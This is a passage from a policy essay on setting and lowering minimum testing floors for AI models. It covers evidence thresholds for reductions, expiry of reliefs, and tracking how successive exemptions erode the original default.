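For dangers that could be catastrophic, starting with a high floor and lowering it later looks better, provided that the regulator states in advance what evidence would justify a reduction. At a ratio of 9 to 1, for example, it could promise to lower the floor from 100% to 70% if full tests of 60 randomly chosen models with low claims showed that no more than two needed over 70%. That would give it about 95% confidence that a 70% floor was enough for at least nine in ten such models. Collecting this evidence at 17 models a year would take more than three years, and by then the oldest results might be a poor guide to new models. The regulator might have to accept a smaller, more recent sample and less confidence.

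Each reduction should also lapse on a fixed date unless new evidence supports it. An expiry date alone offers little protection, as the campaign to make the EU's reliefs permanent shows. It would work better if the regulator had to publish the evidence before renewing a reduction, so that the higher floor returned if the regulator did nothing.

Arnal and Lannoo worry that a series of small changes that each look reasonable could gradually erode the output floor. They propose asking the same five questions about every request, starting with whether it would undermine the floor's purpose as a backstop. If it would, the request is rejected without considering the other four.

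An AI regulator could supplement this test by publishing the floor each year as a share of the original default. Suppose the default is 1,000 hours, the floor is 60%, and three successive exemptions each remove a tenth of the remaining default. The floor is still 60% of the current default, but the minimum has dropped from 600 hours to 437, or 44% of the original default. The regulator would have to restart the comparison whenever it replaced outdated tests with new ones, and it should explain whether the new default is stricter or weaker than the old one.
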